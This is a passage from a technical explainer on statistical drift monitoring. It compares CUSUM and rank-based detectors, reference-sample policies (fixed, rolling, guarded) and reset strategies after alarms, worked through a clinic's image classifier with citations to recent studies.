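Each multiplier is the gambler's probability divided by the probability without a change. The multipliers average 1 when there is no change, so the bet is fair. The next score is −0.1, so the gambler's wealth falls by a fifth. If the gambler had assumed a probability of 1/5 for every gap, a score above 1.1 would have tripled the wealth. But two of the three scores may have landed in the top gap only because the reference sample happened to contain no very high score, which made that gap wide.

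The odds are exact, so this method needs no penalty and no $\delta$. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for any distribution and any sample size, averaged over the reference samples the clinic might have drawn. Kuang and Xia choose the gambler's probabilities with a scoring function fixed in advance. With an *order* function, the gambler bets that ranks will be higher or lower than usual, and with a *dispersion* function, that they will be nearer to the ends or the middle. The dispersion function can detect a camera that halves the standard deviation of the scores, a change that the restarting portfolio can't detect. Averaging the wealth from both functions covers both kinds of change.

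Kuang and Xia compared the two approaches with 1,000 reference scores in the nine simulated settings that Shaer and colleagues used. The order bets needed 10% to 23% fewer scores than the penalty method to detect 80% of the changes. They needed 24 scores for an immediate shift of 1, compared with 30 for the penalty method, and 113 compared with 147 for a shift of 2 after about 4,000 unchanged scores. The order bets still take longer to detect a change that comes later, and Kuang and Xia did not include the restarting portfolio, which was designed for late changes.

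The difference was much larger with small reference samples. Kuang and Xia used a small image classifier's uncertainty on heavily corrupted photographs, with 150 trials for each sample size. The table gives the number of photographs needed to detect 80% of the changes:

| Reference scores | Order bets | Order and dispersion | Ordinary conformal detector | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
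| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

These corruptions begin with the first photograph in the stream and are severe, so the table says little about subtle changes or late ones.

Tied scores can break the penalty method. When Kuang and Xia tested it on random zeros and ones with no change, it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, because on average about three quarters of the reference scores are at or below a new one. A clinic that monitors whether answers are right or wrong would have this problem. The rank method, which breaks ties at random, raised false alarms in 3.4% of runs. On normal scores with no change, neither method's false alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit at any sample size.

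### A ceiling on power

The exact odds also show why a finite reference sample can provide only limited evidence. After a change, scores keep landing in the same gaps, so the formula gradually assigns those gaps higher probability. By the time the stream contains as many new scores as the reference sample, the average advantage per score has roughly halved, and it continues to shrink.

Kuang and Xia prove that no other detector can escape this limit if its anytime false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ for every possible distribution. As in Saha and Ramdas's limit for early changes, compare a clinic that has replaced its camera with one that has always used the new camera, here including for its reference sample. However long the streams run, only the $n$ reference scores differ, so a monitor can't distinguish the clinics better than a test of those $n$ scores could. It must stay silent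 with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in the second clinic, which limits its chance of an alarm in the first. For normal scores and a shift of $\mu$,

$$P(\text{ever raising an alarm})\;\le\;\Phi\big(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big).$$

The stored sample therefore solves the problem of an early change only to the extent that it is large. With $\alpha=5\%$, and $\delta=5\%$ for the penalty method, the limits are:

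| Reference scores | Ceiling, shift of 0.1 | Ceiling, shift of 0.3 | Smallest shift the penalty method can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 26% | 91% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 94% | above 99.9% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 0.05 |

With 100 reference scores, the penalty method can't detect a shift of 0.3, although the ceiling allows a detection probability of up to 91%. A real detector may fall well short of that ceiling. The ceiling doesn't apply to monitors that limit only the ARL, such as the one Zhou and colleagues ran with 30 calibration examples, because those monitors may eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

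Kuang and Xia prove that if the false-alarm limit had to hold for every reference sample and every distribution, the monitor would detect any change with probability at most $\alpha$. The stored scores could have come from a source that almost always produces scores like the new camera's and only very rarely produces scores like the stored ones. The limit would have to hold for that source too, so the monitor could only rarely raise an alarm on the new camera's scores.

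A useful guarantee must therefore allow some bad reference samples. The penalty method limits false alarms for each sample outside a share $\delta$, while the rank method limits the average over all samples. The difference matters most to a hospital group that sends one reference sample to 50 clinics. With the rank method, an unlucky sample could cause false alarms at many of the clinics. The penalty method limits the probability of drawing such a sample to $\delta$, but it would miss smaller changes at all 50 clinics.

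## Choosing the reference: fixed, growing or rolling

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only if the reference scores follow the same distribution as the clinic's ordinary scores. If they don't, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The clinic therefore has to decide which photographs count as normal and whether to add new ones to the reference during monitoring.

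### Which data qualify

The classifier's own training data are a bad reference for any score that the classifier computes, because it is more confident on those photographs than on new ones. Suppose the score is the classifier's uncertainty, and it averages 0.4 standard deviations higher on new ordinary photographs than on training photographs. In the running example, the drift before any change is then −0.1 instead of −0.5, and at $h=5$ a false alarm comes about every 60 photographs. Using ten times as many training photographs would not reduce this bias. The reference should come from photographs that the developers kept out of training. Scores that don't depend on the classifier, such as average brightness, don't have this problem.

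An experiment on industrial control systems may show the same effect. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, added a small trainable part to a network that predicts sensor readings, which cut its squared error on normal data by 27.3%. They then scored each prediction error by its distance from a reference set of normal errors. When each model's reference came from its own errors on the data used to fit it, the better predictor was worse at separating attacks from normal operation, with an average precision of 0.452 compared with 0.573 for the original (1 is perfect separation). With the original model's reference, the better predictor scored 0.593. The refitted reference may have been too narrow for later normal data, though the experiment can't isolate the cause.

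The reference and the stream also need to be sampled and processed in the same way. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected artificial changes into a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm at every position in the stream, whether or not the data had changed there. The team had sampled the reference and the stream differently, and this alone made the columns that act as identifiers differ between the two samples.

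Even clean held-out data can be more varied than the stream. A year's photographs may include patients of every age and all kinds of lighting, but the photographs that arrive in an hour cover only a small part of that range, so a test for any difference would raise alarms that are useless to the staff.

### Allowing for expected variation

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) uses a classifier of animal photographs as an example. At night the stream may contain only wolves and owls, which is normal, although the reference also contains daytime animals. An owl in a daytime batch should cause an alarm. The monitor therefore has to compare night images with night images.

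Their method attaches a *context* $c$ to every score $s$, such as the time of day, and tests whether the distribution of $s$ given $c$ has changed. The distribution of $c$ may change freely. The test has four steps:

1. Collect pairs $(s,c)$ from the reference and from recent data.
2. For each recent context, estimate the squared MMD between the reference scores and the recent scores that go with that context. A regression borrows information from similar contexts, so exact matches are unnecessary.
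3. Average these distances over the recent contexts. Contexts that are common now therefore count most, and contexts that no longer occur count for nothing.
4. Estimate the probability $e(c)$ that an observation with context $c$ is recent. Relabel every observation at random with that probability, recompute the average many times, and use the results to find a p-value.

Relabelling without regard to context would spread the night images evenly over both groups. The simulated groups would then not differ in lighting as the real ones do, so the difference measured between the real groups would look too large.

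A CUSUM can use a simpler version of the idea by subtracting from each score the average for the patient's own group. Suppose half of the clinic's reference photographs show patients over 60, whose scores average 0.6, and half show younger patients, whose scores average −0.6. Suppose also that the standard deviation within each group is 0.8, so the scores overall have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a morning when 90% of the patients are over 60, the old camera's scores average 0.48. The drift rises from −0.5 to −0.02, and Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm about every 50 photographs. With the age-group averages subtracted, the drift is −0.5 whatever the mix of ages.

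The common alternative is to make the detector less sensitive. Restoring a drift of −0.5 on such a morning would require an allowance of 0.98. But a new camera that raised the scores by 1 on an ordinary day would then produce a drift of only 0.02, and the monitor would be nearly useless for the change it was built to detect.

The test ignores any change that the context can explain, so the context must be chosen carefully. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest the model's own predictions as a possible context, so that a rise in urgent cases doesn't cause an alarm. But if a new camera makes the classifier label more lesions as urgent, the test will ignore that rise too, even though it is part of the damage. The reference must also contain every context that the stream will produce. If the developers have no night images, the method has nothing to compare night images from the stream with.

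### What each policy does after a sudden change

A *fixed* reference never changes after launch. A *growing* reference adds every new score, and a *rolling* reference keeps only the latest $W$ scores. Adding new scores keeps the reference up to date, but after a change, scores from the new camera contaminate the reference and raise its mean.

The running example shows how much of the signal remains. The increment is the score minus the reference mean minus 0.5, the threshold is 5, and the new camera raises the mean by $s$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore random variation and follow the expected path of the sum, starting from zero.

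With a fixed reference, the drift stays at $s-0.5$. For a shift of $s=1$, the sum reaches 5 after 10 photographs and would keep climbing if the monitor didn't stop.

With a rolling reference, after $k$ new photographs a share $k/W$ of the window comes from the new camera. The drift is $s-0.5-sk/W$, which falls to zero and then turns negative. The sum peaks at

$$\frac{W(s-0.5)^2}{2s},$$

which is 3.75 for a window of 30 and a shift of 1. The peak comes after 15 photographs. After 30, the window contains only new photographs, the sum is back at zero, and the new camera has become the definition of normal.

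If a growing reference starts with $N$ clean scores, its mean after $k$ new photographs is $sk/(N+k)$, and the expected sum peaks at $N\big(s\ln 2s-s+0.5\big)$, which is about $0.19N$ for a shift of 1. If the clinic had no stored sample and the camera changes after 20 photographs, the expected sum peaks at 3.9 and never reaches the threshold of 5. If the camera changes after 1,000 photographs, the expected sum reaches 5 almost as fast as with a fixed reference.

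| Shift | Fixed: photographs needed to reach 5 | Rolling: smallest window that reaches 5 | Growing: fewest clean scores that reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 120 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 600 | 533 |

Real scores vary, so the outcome with a window of 30 is less certain than the expected path suggests. After 15 photographs the sum has a standard deviation of nearly 4, and in more than a third of clinics random variation would push it past 5. After 30 new photographs, less than a day's work, a clinic whose sum has not passed 5 has largely lost its chance to detect the shift, because later scores no longer differ from the reference. With a fixed reference, evidence of the shift keeps accumulating until the alarm.

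Leaving a gap between the window and the present preserves some of the signal. If the window ends $G$ photographs ago, CUSUM compares the first $G$ photographs after the shift with a reference that contains only older photographs from before it, and the peak rises by $G(s-0.5)$. For a window of 30, a gap of 10 raises the peak from 3.75 to 8.75.

Conformal detectors that rank each score among all earlier ones use a growing reference, so they share its weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated them on a change in the mix of classes that harmed a classifier. When the change was present from the first observation, the evidence never grew, because all the scores came from one distribution. When the change followed a short period without it, only a small fraction of the detectors found a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

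### Slow changes and seasons

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes four patterns of change over time. An *abrupt* change happens at once, as when a camera is replaced. An *incremental* change moves smoothly, as when dust builds up on a lens. In a *gradual* change, observations come from both the old and new distributions with changing probabilities, as when a clinic replaces its cameras room by room. A *recurring* change brings back an earlier distribution, as seasons do.

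Suppose dust raises the mean score by 0.001 standard deviations per photograph, or one standard deviation in five working weeks. The scores in a rolling window of 500 are on average about 250 photographs old, so once the window has filled, the reference mean lags the current mean by about 0.25 standard deviations. The drift is $0.25-0.5=-0.25$, and it stays negative however dirty the lens becomes. For this change, the drift would be positive only with a window longer than 1,000 photographs.

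A fixed reference lets the difference build up. The drift turns positive after 500 photographs, and on the expected path the sum reaches 5 after 600, or three working weeks. With a growing reference that starts from 500 clean scores, the sum also reaches 5, but the drift turns positive only after about 707 photographs, because half of the later change enters the reference.

At $h=5$ the rolling monitor would still give some alarms by chance. By Siegmund's formula, they would come about 142 photographs apart at this drift, compared with 938 when nothing has changed. The staff could easily mistake them for ordinary false alarms. At $h=10$ the average wait for an alarm is 2,070 photographs, by which time the mean has moved by two standard deviations. With a fixed reference, the expected path crosses $h=10$ after about 640 photographs.

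However, a fixed reference treats every lasting difference as a fault. If summer tans raise the mean score by 0.75 for three months, the drift is $+0.25$. The monitor then raises an alarm every 17 photographs, more than two a day, for as long as the staff keep restarting it with the same reference. These alarms are not false in the statistical sense, because the distribution has changed. A rolling window of 100 photographs would adapt to the summer scores within three working days. Comparing summer photographs with last summer's also works, but only if the clinic has a year of data and knew in advance that the season mattered.

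No single window length suits both fast and slow changes. The review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that, in detectors that compare two windows, small windows work better for sudden changes but may fail on gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. Some detectors therefore let the window grow until they find a change.

Running a fixed and a moving reference side by side is another solution. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this for quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a secret key from pulses of light and must notice an eavesdropper. Its moving-reference statistic compares a recent block of $M$ time windows with the $R$ windows just before it:

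$$d=U_{\text{recent}}-\frac{M}{R}\,U_{\text{previous}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(d)\approx\Big(1+\frac MR\Big)\mathrm{Var}(U_{\text{recent}}),$$

where $U$ is the total score in a block. Any constant mismatch with the original calibration cancels, and slow ageing of the equipment nearly does. The price is extra noise, because the previous block is itself a small sample. With $M=32$ and $R=48$, the standard deviation is 29% higher. An attacker who increases the interference more slowly than the length of the moving reference can evade this statistic, but the fixed-reference statistics eventually detect the attack. A clinic that copied the design would need higher thresholds, since each monitor adds its own false alarms.

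### Guarded references

A *guarded* reference updates only while the recent scores look normal. Suppose the clinic uses a rolling window of 30 but stops updating it while the CUSUM is above 2. After a shift of 1, the expected path passes 2 after about five photographs. The window then contains five photographs from the new camera, so its mean is 0.17, and the drift stays near 0.33 instead of falling to zero. The alarm comes after about 14 photographs, compared with 10 for a fixed reference. With an unguarded window, the expected path never reaches the alarm threshold.

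The guard doesn't help with the dusty lens, because the sum on the expected path stays at zero. After a harmless permanent change, the guard can also prevent the reference from ever updating, because the scores keep looking abnormal. Leaving out scores because they are high also makes the reference mean too low, since some of them are ordinary.

In *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2019) describe a reference as a group $R_t$ that a rule updates with each new observation, $R_t=L(x_t,R_{t-1})$. The rule can keep a sliding window or a random sample of the past. They added an "anomaly-aware" sample, designed to keep unusual observations from distorting what counts as normal. None of the 20 detectors they built from different combinations of parts was best on every kind of data.

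Shi and colleagues compared the policies directly, using the stored outputs of five published attack detectors. The fixed reference was the mean and covariance of each detector's errors during normal training. The rolling one came from a 12-hour window that ended an hour before the scores it judged, and it changed every hour. The guarded version skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores were above a high recent percentile, for at most 24 updates in a row, so it couldn't get stuck for good. The table gives the AUC for telling attack moments from normal ones on recordings from a water-treatment test plant:

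| Detector | Fixed | Rolling | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

One attack lasted ten hours, filling most of a 12-hour window, and unguarded updating made every detector worse. With the guard, FuSAGNet did better than it had with a fixed reference. For GeCo, updating removed almost all of the signal, and the results were identical with and without the guard, which suggests that the guard rarely or never paused the updates. GeCo also had little to gain from updating, because its fixed reference still described normal operation well. A threshold set on training data flagged 1.3% of normal moments for GeCo, compared with about 80% for the other four detectors.

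Updating helped much more on a water-distribution system, where the normal errors of three detectors had moved far from their training values. Guarded updates raised those detectors' AUCs by 0.20 to 0.34. Across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, using guarded updates everywhere raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.751 with a fixed reference to 0.759. Updating only where the typical score was more than ten times its expected normal value raised it to 0.809.

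This rule needs no attack labels, but it used the whole recording, which a live monitor wouldn't have. It also did not generalize to short batches in a chemical plant, where only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected improved. The AUC measures how well the scores rank individual moments, not how soon a CUSUM would raise an alarm.

Sometimes only the threshold needs updating. For NSIBF, Shi and colleagues kept the fixed reference and set the threshold from the previous 12 hours of scores. The detector then flagged 71.1% of attack moments and 3.3% of normal ones. With the guarded reference and a threshold that also moved, it flagged 40.2% and 4.7%.

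### Streams without a clean start

All three policies need some normal data in the stream or the store, but a single conversation may contain very little. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) tried to locate the message at which a conversation turns to a request, often the second or fourth. With earlier messages in the same conversation as the reference, the detector raised an alarm in 99% of the conversations where nothing had changed. Its balanced score was 0.443, below the benchmark of 0.5 and no better than always choosing the fourth message. Using normal messages from elsewhere as the reference raised the score to 0.581 with a representation based on word counts and to 0.715 with embeddings. This advantage depended on how the detector was tuned. After tuning on the 40 official training conversations, only seven of which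 had no change, the score on the official test set was 0.486.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a decline in accuracy that began with the first turn. Three older language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each held 30 conversations of 100 turns, tracking something like a budget or a warehouse's stock. A program computed the right answer at every turn. With only the conversation so far to work from, the models had an accuracy of about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only about 0.1 from turn 21 on. Accuracy collapsed even when the questions never became harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the history, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.65 to 0.71.

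If a monitor used the first 20 turns of a GPT-4o-mini conversation as its reference, it would set normal accuracy at about 0.34, because those turns include both a good start and a steep decline. Accuracy later settled near 0.09, so the monitor would measure a fall of 0.25, when the real fall from the opening turns was 0.52. Shortening the reference to the first five turns doesn't solve the problem, because five right-or-wrong answers give a very poor estimate of accuracy.

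Accuracy also collapsed in the conversations Şenol used to set thresholds, which had questions of constant difficulty and were supposed to represent normal operation. As a result, most configurations of the detectors that monitored accuracy had no threshold that kept false alarms to the 5% target. Measures that can be computed without knowing the right answers, such as the similarity of repeated answers, mostly stayed steady or rose as accuracy fell.

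A usable reference for such a system has to come from outside the conversation it monitors. The opening turns of many other conversations would provide a larger sample from before most of the damage. Conversations in which the model receives a verified summary would let us measure normal accuracy at turn 60, which we can't measure from opening turns.

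## What to reset after an alarm

Every monitor with a finite ARL eventually raises an alarm, and the clinic must then decide how to restart it. "Reset" can mean three operations with different effects. CUSUM automatically returns its sum to zero whenever it would otherwise go negative, without an alarm or human decision. A *statistic reset* sets the sum to zero after an alarm and keeps the reference sample. A *reference reset* replaces the reference sample, which changes the baseline for judging new data.

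Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *gridcp*, a Python package for change detection, suggest restarting the detector after each alarm when a stream has several changes. If the monitor stores a reference, the user must also choose which reference to restart with. The table compares the choices in the running example, where the threshold is 5 and the new camera raises the mean score by 1. The sum restarts from zero in every case.

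| What happened | Keep the old reference | Build a new one from current photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the alarm was false | Next false alarm after 938 photographs on average | The same at best, usually with a smaller and noisier reference |
| A harmless change that will last | An alarm about every 10 photographs | Normal monitoring of the new camera |
| A harmful change, not yet repaired | An alarm about every 10 photographs | No further sign of the harm |
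| A harmful change, since repaired | Normal monitoring of the old camera | The repaired camera looks abnormal |

The statistic needs a reset in all four cases. Otherwise the sum rises by half a unit per photograph while the fault lasts and reaches about 100 after a working week. If someone then repairs the camera, the sum takes almost another week to fall below the threshold. A reset is also needed because the ARL describes only a detector that has just started. Ramdas describes a rule that stops at observation 1 or observation 7 with equal probability. Its ARL is 4, but a run that has not stopped after six observations is certain to stop at the next one. Restarting CUSUM from zero gives the next run the same ARL as the first if the scores are independent and the reference is unchanged.

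A limit on the anytime false-alarm probability covers only a single run. Ten independent runs, each with a limit of 5%, can have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### How a reset can hide the problem

Suppose the monitor tracks the classifier's errors, and the new camera raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, as in the earlier example. After a reference reset, the monitor treats an error rate of 40% as normal. The classifier misses about 200 urgent lesions in the next 1,000 photographs, compared with about 50 at the old error rate, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the clinic later repairs the camera, a monitor that detects only increases won't register the change. It would also miss a second failure of the same kind, because the error rate would only return to the 40% reference.

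Keeping the old reference can also hide a problem. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, monitored ship motors by tracking the difference between measured and predicted winding temperature. On one ship, this difference dropped from around 0 to around −7 after maintenance changed the cooling. If the motor had later overheated, the difference would have had to rise about seven units before the motor began to look too hot.

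Their remedy relies on knowing that an overheating fault raises the temperature a lot within a few hours, whereas a harmless shift is smaller, can go either way and lasts more than a day. After a harmless shift, they estimate the new offset from data collected after the detection and correct for it, without retraining the temperature model. In tests on operating data from ships, with simulated overheating added, this improved fault detection after sudden shifts. The clinic has no comparable rule for telling a harmful change in the scores from a harmless one, so it has to look at diagnoses.

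Routine reference resets are most dangerous when a fault develops slowly. In the earlier example, dust on the lens raises the mean score by 0.001 per photograph. If the clinic answers each alarm by collecting 400 new photographs as a reference, the mean is already 0.2 above the average of those photographs when monitoring restarts. On the expected path, the next alarm comes 400 photographs later. Each cycle therefore takes 800 photographs, or 20 working days, which is close to the 23 working days between ordinary false alarms. The staff would see nothing unusual, even though dust would raise the reference mean by another 0.8 standard deviations each cycle.

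The clinic should therefore keep one standard that it never resets, such as a maximum acceptable error rate or a comparison with the photographs from launch. A new camera may change what a typical photograph looks like, but it doesn't change how many missed urgent lesions are acceptable.

### From the alarm to the restart

A reference reset that avoids these problems has five steps:

1. Diagnose the alarm, with the old reference still in place.
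2. If the change is harmless and permanent, estimate when it began.
3. Collect photographs from after the change.
4. Build the new reference from them, and recalculate the threshold for its size.
5. Restart from zero, and keep the old reference in storage.

With one real change a year, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Resetting only the statistic gives the clinic an easy way to test an alarm further. If the alarm was false, the chance of another within the next day (40 photographs) is about 4%, whereas a lasting shift of 1 almost always causes one. A second alarm within a day therefore raises the probability of a real change from 9% to about 70%. Smaller shifts take longer to cause a second alarm. The clinic should still check whether anyone has changed the camera as soon as the first alarm occurs.

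If the cause is a fault, the clinic repairs it and keeps the old reference. The alarms should then stop, which helps confirm the repair. If the inputs are corrupt, resetting the reference is pointless because the corrupt data would go straight into the new one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found that bad data refilled their detector's memory immediately after a reset, so they screened the inputs before the detector received them. The screen caught 99.9% of blatant corruption but only 0.5% of a subtle kind they designed to evade it.

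**The date of the change.** The last time the sum was zero before the alarm gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi et al., 2026) used this rule in simulations of a radio link that must predict interference from other devices. For two abrupt changes, the median absolute errors were 113 and 128 time slots, while typical detection delays were 200 to 370 slots. Errors were much larger in about one run in ten, when the change came during the 600 slots after an earlier alarm. The system accepted no new alarms in that period, so the estimate came from a later detection.

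Statisticians can also compute a set of plausible dates for the change after an alarm. The older methods applied only to CUSUM, required both distributions to be known exactly, and were valid only in the limit of late changes and rare false alarms. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) introduced a nonparametric method, and *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removed the need to know the form of either distribution. The latest date in the set is the safest starting point for the new reference data, because an earlier date could include photographs from before the change.

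It is often simpler to use only photographs that arrive after the alarm, without estimating the date of the shift. The scores that caused the alarm are a biased sample because they had to be high to cause it. In a false alarm in the running example, the last ten or so scores average about 1 even though the true mean is 0. A reference built from those ten would make a real shift of 1 look like no change. Starting after the alarm removes this bias and discards about ten photographs if detection was fast. With a slower detector, such as KCUSUM, more than 200 usable photographs may have arrived before the alarm, and estimating the date is worth the trouble.

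**The new reference.** Sometimes only part of the old reference is obsolete. *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates separately whether a regression's coefficients or its noise variance has changed, and gives less weight to old information only for the part that did. If the new camera shifts the mean score but not the spread, the clinic could keep its old estimate of the standard deviation and relearn only the mean. A smaller reference also needs a higher threshold, such as the 6.34 calculated earlier for 100 scores.

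If the clinic retrains the classifier, it has to rebuild the reference for every score the classifier computes, even if the camera is unchanged.

### The blind period

Between the alarm and the restart, the monitor can't detect a further change. This *blind period* lasts as long as it takes to collect the new reference. At 40 photographs a day, collecting 100 photographs takes two and a half working days and collecting 400 takes ten. If the monitor uses diagnoses and the clinic obtains one for every tenth photograph, collecting 400 diagnoses takes 100 working days.

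If changes occur once every 250 working days on average, the chance of another during a ten-day blind period is about 4%. But changes probably come in clusters, because a clinic that buys a new camera may also update its software that week. If a second change occurs halfway through collecting the new reference, the reference will mix two distributions and may not match later data.

The clinic can shorten the blind period by restarting with 100 photographs at the higher threshold and enlarging the reference after further checks. During that period, it can also run a rank-based detector of the kind Kuang and Xia tested with 20 to 50 reference scores, or monitor the diagnoses separately.

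### What old photographs leave behind

Suppose a share $q$ of the new reference comes from before a shift of $s$. The reference mean is then $(1-q)s$ above the old one, while the new camera's mean is $s$ above it. Every ordinary photograph from the new camera therefore looks too high by

$$s-(1-q)s=qs .$$

For a shift of 1, the drift with no further change is $-0.5+q$, and Siegmund's formula gives the ARL at a threshold of 5:

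| Share of old photographs | Offset | ARL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 938 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 620 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 415 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 38 |

After a downward shift, the reference mean is too high instead of too low, and with 20% old photographs the delay in detecting a later rise of 1 grows from about 10 photographs to 15.

Software defaults can leave many old observations in the new baseline. The CUSUM in Menelaus, an open-source Python library for detecting distribution shift, combines the two resets. At the first observation after an alarm, it sets both sums to zero and re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from the last 30 observations. If the alarm came 10 photographs after the camera change, 20 of those 30 are from the old camera. With the clinic's allowance, the sum would then drift upward by about 0.1 per photograph, although nothing further had changed. The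 published code also returns the position counter to zero at a reset without clearing the list of stored observations, so it computes the new sums starting from the first observations in the stream instead of the new ones.

### Fifty monitors

The clinic might watch 50 scores at once, such as the components of an embedding. If the monitors are independent and each has an ARL of 938, a false alarm occurs on average every $938/50\approx19$ photographs, or about twice a day.

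If the clinic replaces the reference for all 50 scores after every alarm, no reference lasts long. A reference built from the 19 or so photographs since the last reset has a standard error of 0.23, and about one monitor in six would then have an ARL of 160 or less, which leads to more alarms and resets. If the clinic waits for 100 new photographs each time, the system spends only about 16% of its time monitoring. Replacing only the reference of the monitor that raised the alarm loses less monitoring time, but with 400 photographs per replacement, about 15 of the 50 monitors would be unable to detect a shift at any moment.

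The better remedy is to make false alarms rarer. A combined ARL of 938 requires each monitor to have an ARL of about 46,900, which takes a threshold of 8.9. This raises the delay for a shift of 1 from 10 photographs to 18. Alarms are then rare enough for the staff to diagnose each one before they replace anything.

### Measured costs and benefits

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, measured the labeling cost of an outdated reference when the change is harmless. The monitored model predicts income from US census survey data and was trained on Californian records. The monitor sees every input for free but pays for labels. It buys every label as long as the inputs differ from its Californian reference, and only the labels can raise an alarm. Inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. But the model,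 which is wrong on 17.1% of Californian records, is wrong on 27.8% of South Dakota's and only 14.9% of Washington's.

In Washington, the monitor with a fixed reference requested at least 99.8% of all labels, although its planned budget was between 0.2% and 1%. Cao then allowed the monitor to replace its input reference, but only if it can reject, after at least 2,000 labels, the hypothesis that the error rate is at or above the tolerated 20.1%. With a 1% budget, this version requested 2.2% of the labels (about 4,300) over the 200,000 inputs after the change, and 0.7% in the final part of the run. None of the 500 streams had a false alarm.

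The reset kept the accumulated evidence about the error rate, so accepting the new inputs didn't erase any sign of harm. However, if the model becomes harmful partway through a safety test, the earlier good results still count, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Cao allowed at most three resets and tested them only on the income task. The clinic would need 50 working days to collect 2,000 diagnoses, even if every lesion got one.

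Many systems reset the model itself at every alarm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested whether this helps in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* They used four synthetic data generators, three kinds of model and three detectors. Each generator produced 500 streams of 1,000 observations with one abrupt change near the middle. The models kept learning throughout, and an alarm made them start again from scratch.

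When the change was severe, as when the correct labels flipped, detection clearly reduced the error. When it was mild, streams with a correct alarm had a higher error than models that simply kept learning. More false alarms went with a higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations and with a lower one in two. Where repeated correct alarms were significantly related to the error, they also usually went with a higher one. These are correlations between streams, so some may arise because difficult streams cause both errors and alarms. But the results for mild changes fit the explanation that a reset discards useful learning, because the old knowledge was still mostly right.

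Mahmood and colleagues compared discarding a predictor's old data after an alarm with keeping it. The predictor is meant to give an upper bound that holds in 99% of time slots. After each accepted alarm, they rebuilt the detector's reference and the interference levels that the predictor uses. One version then discarded the predictor's older data, while another kept up to 1,000 observations per level and sorted them into the new levels. After an abrupt change, the bound held in 97.5% of slots when old data was discarded and 98.6% when it was kept. When nothing changed, the version that discarded data still started over after about five false alarms per run, and its bound held in 97.4% of slots instead of 98.7%.

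A third version trained only on the data between the estimated change and the alarm. Its bound held in 87.3% of slots, compared with 93.0% for a sliding window. So a detector can get a new reference while the model it monitors keeps its old training data. Keeping the old data worked well here because it helped to estimate rare extremes. After a concept shift, old labels can be wrong, and keeping them would do more harm.

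Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. A retrained model first handles a fifth of the inputs, then all of them, and the system rolls back to the old model if the new one does worse.

They compared the system with simpler policies on 13 streams, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for each action. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or at every alarm. Removing the trial stage for new models improved the system's score on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream with subtle corruption, the system rolled back some models but still did worse than both retraining policies in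 all 30 runs.

On four streams, the cautious system beat both retraining policies and doing nothing when one retraining counted as much as about 240 to 960 wrong predictions. It also did fewer unnecessary retrainings. On a stream with one abrupt change, it retrained twice before the change, while the policy that retrained at every alarm did so 17 times.

The full cycle would take the clinic about 6,390 observations, or 160 working days. When labels arrive 800 observations late, waiting for enough of them takes about 2,690 observations, and the two trial stages take another 3,700. If a camera shifts the scores but preserves their ranking, choosing a new cut-off from a few hundred diagnosed lesions would probably be much faster than retraining. Staff can check the classifier's answers by hand until the new cut-off is ready.
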